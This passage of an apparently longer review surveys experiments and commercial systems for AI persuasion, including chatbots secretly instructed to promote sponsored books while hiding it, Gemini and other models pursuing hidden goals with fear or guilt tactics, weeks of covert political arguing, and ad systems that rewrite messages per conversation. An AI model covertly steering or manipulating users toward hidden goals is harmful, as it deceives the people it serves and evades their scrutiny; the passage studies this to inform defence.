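In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

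The second experiment compared eight strategies, and those that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign, with an effect on signing of 16.2 percentage points. The effect was 21.2 points when the model helped people plan exactly how they would act, and 23.7 points when it could choose among all the other strategies during the conversation.

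Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on signing, but this is weak evidence because they compared only eight strategies. The estimate was 0.18, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.79, so even a strong relationship is possible. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction and found a correlation of 0.05, which is also imprecise. The information strategy's poor results are more informative, as is the difference in who responded. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. Much of what the chatbot achieved was getting sympathisers to act, which campaigners call mobilisation.

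In a donation experiment by the team that tested the debaters, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Information may therefore also persuade people to act, if it covers the results of acting and not just the issue.

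Signing a petition takes little effort, and part of a small bonus is little money to give away, so neither experiment shows that a chatbot could get someone to vote or to give a large sum of their own money.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. This is a substantial share for a nine-minute conversation, and it is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

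In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

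If the effects of political conversations fade at this rate, a campaign that won a voter over in January would have lost most of the effect by a November election. It would do better to hold the conversations shortly before people vote, or to repeat them. It is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. This matters a great deal for a system like Clogger, whose main advantage is that it can keep talking to the same people at almost no cost.

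### Why strong persuasion leaves little for tailoring to add

If the same arguments work on everyone, even an extremely persuasive chatbot gains nothing from tailoring its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their 0.43 percentage point gain from tailoring as a sign that people differ only slightly in which arguments work on them.

Making many claims may also make targeting unnecessary. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people: each claim adds a little, a long list looks like a strong case, or a longer list is more likely to include something that appeals to the listener. Suppose the third is right, and each voter responds to two of the ten arguments for a policy. An ad with one argument chosen at random would work on a fifth of voters. With perfect profiles, a campaign could show each voter an argument that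 works on them. But a chatbot that makes all ten arguments would also work on every voter, without knowing anything about them in advance.

On this account, tailoring should matter most when the AI can say only a little, as in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4 had a sentence or two at a time. The evidence from short messages doesn't clearly support this. Hackenburg and Margetts' messages were about 200 words long, and tailoring didn't make them more persuasive. An experiment that varied both the length of the conversation and the use of personal data would be a better test.

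The evidence against tailoring also comes mostly from studies of opinions. The petition experiments suggest that what changes opinions may not change actions, and tailoring slightly raised donations in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment. Personal data could help a campaign mobilise people even if every message were the same. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign that knew who its supporters were could send them the chatbot first.

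## Experiments on hidden influence and on labels

In many of the experiments so far, participants knew or could easily guess that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. But voters would not be told that they were dealing with Clogger. A voter could miss any one of three facts while noticing the other two: that a machine wrote the message, that the message was meant to persuade, and that it was tailored to them. Similarly, a shopper may know that an assistant is a chatbot but not that a sponsor pays for its recommendations.

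### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Companies have begun to sell advertising inside chatbots, so shopping is a natural setting for testing hidden goals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495. (Two of the researchers also ran the GPT-4 debates described above.) The software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw.

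Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others each talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbots fetched five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, along with a detection score explained below.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
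|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to promote the sponsored books | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked one, but telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

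The chatbots praised the sponsored books and talked down the rest. When told to promote, they attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often, and described many of them only briefly and flatly. They also told readers that a book suited their tastes 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, although the sponsored books were chosen at random and so suited readers no better on average. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot used more of any of these tactics, and the link was strongest for the caveats. But the experiment didn't control when the chatbots used each tactic, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

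### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the average share of named books that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias. When the chatbot promoted the books without labels, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of their answers were right:

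0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

The score was therefore low because few people reported anything, not because they guessed wrong. By the same calculation, about 10% reported bias even with the neutral chatbot. Promotion raised that figure by about 13 points but changed the choices of at least 34% of people.

However, this measure probably understates what people noticed. Participants in the labelled version scored only 35.1%, even though they had read a warning and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without counting sponsorship as bias. If so, some people in the unlabelled versions may also have recognised a sales pitch without calling it bias.

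People were much more aware of the influence in an earlier experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products before a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 61% noticed the steering. It is easier to see which product an assistant keeps recommending when there are only two.

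Steering had a weaker but still significant effect on the people who noticed it, so noticing doesn't make people immune. This doesn't show how much noticing protects them, because people who notice may differ in other ways, such as being more sceptical of salespeople to begin with.

### What concealment and labels cost the seller

Telling the chatbots to hide their intent reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 percentage points, about 60% of the increase that promotion had produced over the neutral chatbot. These chatbots described the unsponsored books more fully and gave fewer personal reasons for choosing the sponsored ones. Reports of bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, largely because the chatbots persuaded less.

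Labels reduced the seller's success by only 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this experiment, a seller would have done 14.8 points better by labelling the promotion openly than by hiding it. These results give reason to doubt both that the most covert system is the most persuasive and that labels protect shoppers.

The labels may have had a larger effect than the headline estimate. The 95% confidence interval for their effect, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so labels could have removed more than a third of the gain from promotion. The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions about three weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two rounds depend on the samples being alike. This does not affect the comparison between labelling and concealment.

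### The dollar, the debriefing and the stakes

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people persuaded by a chatbot valued their books as much as other participants did. But about two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much about the book they had picked, whoever had recommended it.

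Next, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three promotion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they must have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

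A common objection to these experiments is that they involve low-stakes choices among unfamiliar products, and the dollar result supports it. Someone who has no favourite among several well-reviewed novels loses little by taking a suggestion, especially after asking for one. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot could change someone's choice of mortgage or candidate, but a better guide to everyday purchases, many of which are also cheap and unfamiliar. A real advertiser might persuade more shoppers, since it could promote products that suited them instead of random ones.

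### Hidden goals in advice

In nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro secretly try to move participants towards a position on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. The control group read one-sided information cards.

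In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their position or agreed to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. On investments, both versions also beat the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to stake a small bonus on their choice. The openly manipulative instructions had an advantage only in strengthening preferences people already held.

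For health, by contrast, only the version with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at reversing preferences, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The cards were also more persuasive there, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from other users.

These results suggest that hidden goals are hard to police, because a chatbot can pursue one with few obvious manipulative tactics. A user who watches for guilt trips may miss it. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less persuasion, though this doesn't show that they reduced it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes similar work by Sabour and colleagues (2025), who found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being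 told which tactics to use.

The DeepMind experiments don't fully address the objection about stakes. The topics were serious, but the funds and supplements were invented, so nobody could have had experience with them. The sums were also small, a few dollars at most.

People recognise some kinds of manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, commercial agendas and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, and some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. Manipulation is probably harder to spot in ordinary use, where there is usually no neutral reply for comparison.

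### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a recommendation gives it an opportunity to persuade, but a chatbot with a political goal has to wait for an opportunity or create one. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

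In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden arguments shifted it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero.

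The chatbot had few chances to argue, even though the researchers had chosen an issue that comes up easily in talk about money and jobs, and had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw the topic mentioned.

Lack of opportunity does not fully explain why the hidden arguments had less effect. Among people who received them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats suggested the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they did not change their minds more. The mentions were also short, with the sentences naming basic income totalling 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

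A slanted chatbot was more persuasive when people had to discuss its subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The hidden arguments made people slightly more suspicious of the chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than the group that used only the unmodified chatbot did. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the experiment. Their opinions of basic income moved by only 0.05 points, also on a five-point scale.

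This experiment is the closest in this section to a Clogger-style campaign, because it lasted for weeks and people used the chatbot for their own purposes. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. But the chatbot followed one cautious set of instructions and had no feedback loop for learning which openings or arguments worked. A company willing to raise politics more often might persuade more people, at the risk of more of them noticing. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

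### Tailoring that people cannot see

A chatbot might also use information that people don't realise it has. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they had chosen. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size. In one of the first two conversations, the chatbot received these measurements without the participant's knowledge and adapted its tone to them.

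Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Their opinions also seemed to shift more often when it had them. Across all four of each person's conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The gap in ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Knowing about the tailoring may have weakened its effect on ratings, but the disclosure always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the change. There was no clear evidence that disclosure changed the effect on opinions.

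It is also uncertain whether the bodily signals themselves caused the difference. The chatbot that received them had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might have made it more persuasive regardless of the signals. Giving the chatbot another participant's measurements would test this, much as Hackenburg and Margetts used messages written for the wrong attributes. The study had only 24 participants, so its result justifies running that test but is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

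### Warning people about tailoring

If tailoring works because people don't notice it, pointing it out should help them resist it. Carrella and colleagues tested this with people who scored either high or low on openness to experience. Each person rated 15 political ads. Ten matched their personality, and five of those, chosen at random, came with a popup. In the later two studies, the popup stayed on the screen until they closed it and said that the ad's style seemed designed to appeal to them, likely because of microtargeting.

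The warnings made no meaningful difference to how persuasive people found the matched ads. Each of the three main studies had enough participants to give it at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in ratings. The studies did not test whether the warnings changed anyone's opinion of a party or policy.

Another approach is to teach people to recognise targeted ads for themselves. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, participants learned about their own personality before they saw any ads. According to Carrella and colleagues, this made them better at identifying ads aimed at them, but the experiment did not measure whether those ads persuaded them less. Given the results with popups, it would be unsafe to assume that the ads became less persuasive.

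### Labelling text as AI-written

People often can't tell whether an AI wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. When the message had no label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

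Participants read the same text with a label attributing it to an expert AI model, a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how much the text persuaded them. Across all three groups, support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the effect by about a fifth.

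The choice of messages may have favoured this result. The messages relied on evidence, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so readers had little reason to discount them after learning who wrote them. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound more credible. A label might matter more for a message that depends on the writer's supposed personal experience, because learning that a machine wrote it would undermine the story.

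Labels can affect what people think of an ad even if they don't change what people do. In Ai, Liu and colleagues' *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. They tended to dislike the positions that made the ad most noticeable, and labelling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference towards putting it at the end. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang and colleagues, 2025) also examined how people perceive advertising chatbots, but according to Ai and colleagues, it did not vary the ad's position in a controlled way. Preferences about position and stated willingness to click can't show whether a label protects buyers.

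### Explaining the manipulation as it happens

A more detailed warning has had a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, such as one in favour of risky ways to manage their money. About half of them used an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then tagged manipulative replies. Users could open a tagged reply to see the suspect phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

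People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who were not warned also rated the chatbot's intentions more favourably, giving an average of 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among those who were warned. Most people who were not warned evidently did not realise what the chatbot was trying to do.

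The explanations plausibly had a different effect from the other labels because they identified what was wrong with a specific reply. "Sponsored" or "written by AI" shows a reader where a message came from, but gives no particular reason to reject what it says. The explanations also included an outright warning that the chatbot might be working against participants, so some may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible.

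The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether such warnings would also lead people to reject good advice. Even with the warnings, people offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

The larger obstacle is detecting the manipulation. The researchers had the chatbot plan a tactic and a goal before each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan, not from the conversation. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by reading them, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an LLM's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. For now, this kind of protection depends on access to the manipulative system's plans, which the people running a covert campaign would have no reason to provide.

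## Commercial systems that learn from customers' responses

The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued for eight weeks without learning which of its arguments worked. Companies have more reason to build a system that learns, and many customers to learn from. Meta has published a test of such a system on Facebook ads, and the travel site Fliggy one on price negotiations with hotels. ChatGPT, which began carrying ads in February 2026, can now reword them to suit the conversation.

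### Meta's ad-writing model

Businesses that advertise on Facebook can use Meta's Text Generation tool, which suggests other versions of the ad text they type. They can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned by imitating examples of rewritten ads and had no information about which ads people clicked on.

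Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta added that information. Advertisers had long tested several texts of their own for the same ad, so Meta had records of ads with the same image, title and targeting settings but different wording. The researchers paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They also tried training it to predict click rates directly, but that version was worse at ranking similar texts. RL then trained the ad writer, a small Llama 2 model, to raise this score:

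training score = predicted reward − β × drift − α × length

The drift penalty is the one described earlier. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The score did not measure accuracy, so advertisers were responsible for catching false claims. Meta called the trained model AdLlama.

The pairs may not be perfectly fair comparisons, because two texts with the same targeting settings can still reach different people. If Facebook happened to show one text mostly to people who click on a lot of ads, that text would perform better regardless of its wording.

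From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained by imitation. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks for every thousand times an ad appeared. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the improvement is probably real but could be very small.

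AdLlama was a further-trained copy of the imitation model it was tested against, so the test is a good measure of what feedback adds. AdLlama's training changed the model that writes the text, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model only picked among a chatbot's replies. The test did not compare AdLlama with human copywriters or with having no AI tool.

Better wording may explain only part of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created the same number of ads as the others but 18.5% more versions of them (19.9 per advertiser, compared with 16.8). Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. Having more versions to choose from could therefore have raised the click rate even if no single text had improved. The 6.7% is the effect of giving an advertiser the tool, which is what Meta wanted to know, and the effect of the wording alone could be smaller.

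AdLlama did not tailor its text to individuals. Its input was the advertiser's original text, with no information about who would read the new version. Its reward came from click rates pooled over everyone who had seen an ad, so it learned to write for the average viewer. Any matching happened afterwards, when the delivery system decided who would see the ad and in which version, which is microtargeting with a handful of finished messages.

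Jiang and colleagues also used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which they regard as the true goal but found too rare to give a usable signal. Clicks can rise without anyone changing their mind, and a 6.7% rise in clicks means 6.7% more sales only if the additional visitors are as likely to buy as the others.

AdLlama also learned only from old ads, and the results of its own ads were not used to train it further. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing this next, so that the model could test styles nobody had used before. They also suggest using the method for personalised emails and for public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination.

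### Fliggy's hotel negotiator

Fliggy, a travel site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, contacts hotel managers to persuade them to change their prices, partly to match what competitors offer. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to do this. In each conversation, the model must follow a set procedure, avoid promising too much, and keep track of several related prices, such as what the guest pays and what the hotel receives.

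The reward had three sources. The main one was a reward model trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, which business staff, language experts and human negotiators had helped to prepare. A second language model judged qualities such as warmth and whether the agent had followed the procedure. Automatic rules checked the numbers and looked for forbidden terms. The judge and the rules adjusted the main score:

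total reward = main score × (1 ± adjustment / 100)

The adjustment could not exceed 100, so at most it doubled the main score or cancelled it.

Fliggy's agent learned from what staff thought a persuasive reply looked like, not from hotels' decisions, whereas AdLlama learned from what customers did. Real conversations affected the training through the staff. When the agent discussed only one of several price changes it was supposed to raise, or used the internal term "work-order" with a hotel, the developers rewrote the judge's instructions or added a rule and trained the agent further. They used no drift penalty and relied on these fixes to stop the agent from exploiting the reward.

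Fliggy tested the agent in 9,653 live conversations. It secured agreement on 25.3% of the requested price changes, compared with 19.3% for Fliggy's previous system (p < 0.001). According to Zeng, Chen and colleagues, human negotiators do about as well as the new agent. The previous system was an earlier kind of chatbot that worked by identifying what the other person wanted. The new agent had both a modern language model and RL training, so the live test can't show how much of the 6-point gain came from RL.

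Three experts rated replies in 30 conversations. The average rating was 3.43 out of 5 for the original Qwen model, 3.80 after training on preferred replies without RL, and 4.63 with the full method. The researchers also tried two standard RL methods; one scored 4.30, and the other left the model worse than it was at the start. These ratings suggest that RL can help a good deal, depending on how it is done, but the experts were only rating conversations and did not have to decide whether to cut a hotel's prices.

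The agent may have succeeded mainly by getting more managers to talk to it. The share who responded to its opening line rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. Dividing the success rate by the response rate gives:

old system: 19.3 / 46.7 = 41%

new agent: 25.3 / 58.9 = 43%

Among managers who responded, the new agent did hardly better than the old one. This calculation is rough because one conversation can cover several price changes, and because the additional managers who stayed may have been harder to persuade. The result still fits Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues treat the response rate as a sign of how human the agent seemed, so part of the new agent's success may have come from sounding more human.

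### Automated ads on Meta and Google

People saw AdLlama's suggestions only after an advertiser had selected them. Advertisers can now hand over much more of the work. According to *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026), a business can give Meta an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the system determines the rest, including the audience and the form of the ad. In June 2025, Meta also introduced tools that generate text and images using an advertiser's logo, colours and fonts.

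Google's system drafts ad text from the advertiser's web page and refreshes it at least every 48 hours. It shows a machine-written version only when it predicts that this version will do better than the advertiser's own. Information about the person seeing the ad mainly affects the bidding, rather than the text. Google's software uses more than 20 signals, including location, device, time of day and the search itself, to decide how much showing the ad is worth.

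Meta can also draw on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. In October 2025 it announced that it would start using them that December to help choose the posts and ads people see on its apps, leaving out subjects such as religion, health and politics. These conversations are a rich source of data for microtargeting because people tell chatbots about their plans and worries. The announcement was about which ads people see, not how Meta words them.

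### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads are labelled and appear below the chatbot's answers.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI's ad system chooses which ads to show in ChatGPT. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to find possible ads. A language model trained for the task uses the chat to suggest candidates. Filters then remove ads that are unsuitable or unlikely to interest the user, and an auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. Another model writes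 a neutral introduction to the chosen ad.

Advertisers can set ChatGPT's ad delivery system to optimise for views, clicks or conversions, meaning purchases and other actions the business wants. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported the conversion option in August. To use it, a business sends OpenAI records of what people did after clicking. The system can therefore optimise for something closer to a sale than AdLlama's reward was, although purchases are much rarer than clicks.

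At first, advertisers controlled the wording of their ads. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises businesses to supply many versions of each ad, each with a different angle, so that the system has more opportunities to find a relevant one, which is again a form of microtargeting. Then, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI turned on "creative enhancements" by default. According to the Italian trade publication Engage's *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026), these can change an ad's title, description, images, language and link in real time to suit the conversation. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026) notes that advertisers can opt out.

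This is full tailoring, because two people who ask about mattresses, one with back pain and one with a small budget, could see the same company's ad in different words. Advertisers could read AdLlama's five versions before running them, but they can hardly approve text that the system rewrites while someone is chatting. The person chatting sees the label on the ad but not the original text, so they can't tell what the system changed for them.

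There is no good public evidence yet on whether rewriting makes the ads more persuasive. OpenAI says in its *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers that it does not yet have performance benchmarks across advertisers or industries. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports early results from OpenAI's measurement partners. For WeightWatchers, each customer credited to a ChatGPT ad cost 15.3% less than one credited to search ads. But a firm can credit an ad with a customer who would have signed up anyway, which is the problem Lewis and Rao described. Another partner reported a statistically significant increase in purchases for the wellness brand Dose, which is better evidence that the ads increase sales. Neither result shows what the wording contributed, and both date from before rewriting became the default.

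Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI is also testing ads that some American users can click to start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Users can tell the agent what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the user's original chat.

Sponsored agents are potentially much more persuasive than a line of text below an answer. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, people chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot itself promoted them, and labels reduced this effect only slightly. However, people who click on an ad have already shown some interest, and they know whose agent they are talking to. As with Fliggy's negotiator, the seller also gets replies to adapt to and an outcome that can show whether the conversation worked.

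### What OpenAI says about personal data

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system uses the current chat and basic context, such as language and general location, whether or not the user has turned on personalised ads. If they have, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of them, and which ads they have clicked on or hidden. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

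OpenAI says that advertisers on ChatGPT see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never a user's chats, name or email address. If someone chooses to message a business through an ad, the business sees only those messages. OpenAI also says it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and it does not currently accept political advertising. At launch, it promised safeguards against narrow targeting (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

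These promises protect people's information from advertisers more than they protect people from tailored ads. A mattress company doesn't need to know that a user has back pain if OpenAI's system has that information and can use it to choose or word the ad. Meta's delivery system also matches ads to people on the advertiser's behalf. In commercial advertising, the platform holds the data and charges advertisers for its use, whereas Fung and Lessig assumed that a campaign would have to collect vast amounts of personal data itself.

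OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that separate systems produce the two. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit that supports part of this. The audit found ChatGPT's ads below the answers and separate from the generated text. An audit of placement can't rule out subtler influence on what the answers say, but it does show a difference from the bookshop experiment, where the chatbot worked the sales pitch into its recommendations.

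Other assistants can receive ads even if their developers sell none. AI agents often get information from outside tools, and some of those tools return paid links with their results. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. The ads they found often changed with the topic of the request or with whether the user seemed ready to buy. Only 9.3% carried an explicit label, and the assistant could leave that label out of its answer to the user. Such advertising is rare so far, but it is closer to hidden persuasion than anything OpenAI describes.

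### Which parts of the loop are running

| Part of the loop | AdLlama (2024 test) | Fliggy's negotiator | ChatGPT ads (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the message | Yes, and the advertiser selects it | Yes | Yes, by rewriting the advertiser's text |
| Wording adapts to the person | No | Yes, to the manager's replies | Yes, to the conversation |
| Real outcomes guide who sees what | Yes, in Meta's delivery system | No | Yes, through clicks and conversions |
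| Real outcomes train the writer | Yes, clicks in one round | Only through repairs by staff | Not visible from outside |

Companies have deployed every part of the loop in some product, but none of these systems has been shown to combine them all. Meta trained AdLlama on real responses but gave it no information about the reader. ChatGPT's rewriting system has access to what the reader has just said, but outsiders can't tell whether it has been trained on clicks or purchases. OpenAI could combine the two approaches with existing methods, by training its rewriting model as Meta trained AdLlama and adding the conversation as an input.

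A large platform also has enough data to learn how different kinds of people respond, which a political campaign usually lacks. Take AdLlama's improvement, from a click rate of 3.1% to 3.3%. A click is either 0 or 100, and at these rates its standard deviation is about 17.6 points, so the formula used earlier for votes gives:

views per version = 2 × (2.80 × 17.6 / 0.2)² ≈ 121,000

By Gelman's rule, detecting a difference between two groups that is half the size of that improvement would take 16 times as many views, about 1.9 million per version. A campaign would struggle to pay for that many survey responses. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and although only some see ads, a large advertiser could plausibly get that many views. The advertiser would still be learning about clicks rather than purchases, and a test based on purchases would need far more people.

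No published description of these systems includes anything like Clogger's months-long plan for an individual. ChatGPT's ad history comes closest, since an ad that someone hid in March can affect which ads they see in June. But the history is a record of that person's responses, not a strategy for using an early message to prepare for a later one.

Researchers could test whether the wording of ChatGPT's ads depends on a person's past chats or only on the current one. They could ask the same questions from accounts with different histories and compare the ads, repeating each question to separate tailoring from chance, much as Pouryousef and colleagues did with the tools. This would not show what the rewriting model was trained to maximise, because a model trained for relevance and one trained for sales might write very similar ads. Researchers would need the company's training records to find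 that out.

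## Field experiments on political messages and psychological targeting

Advertising platforms match messages to what people have recently clicked on or asked about. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed in 2016 to go further by inferring voters' personalities from their data and writing to each of them accordingly.

### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

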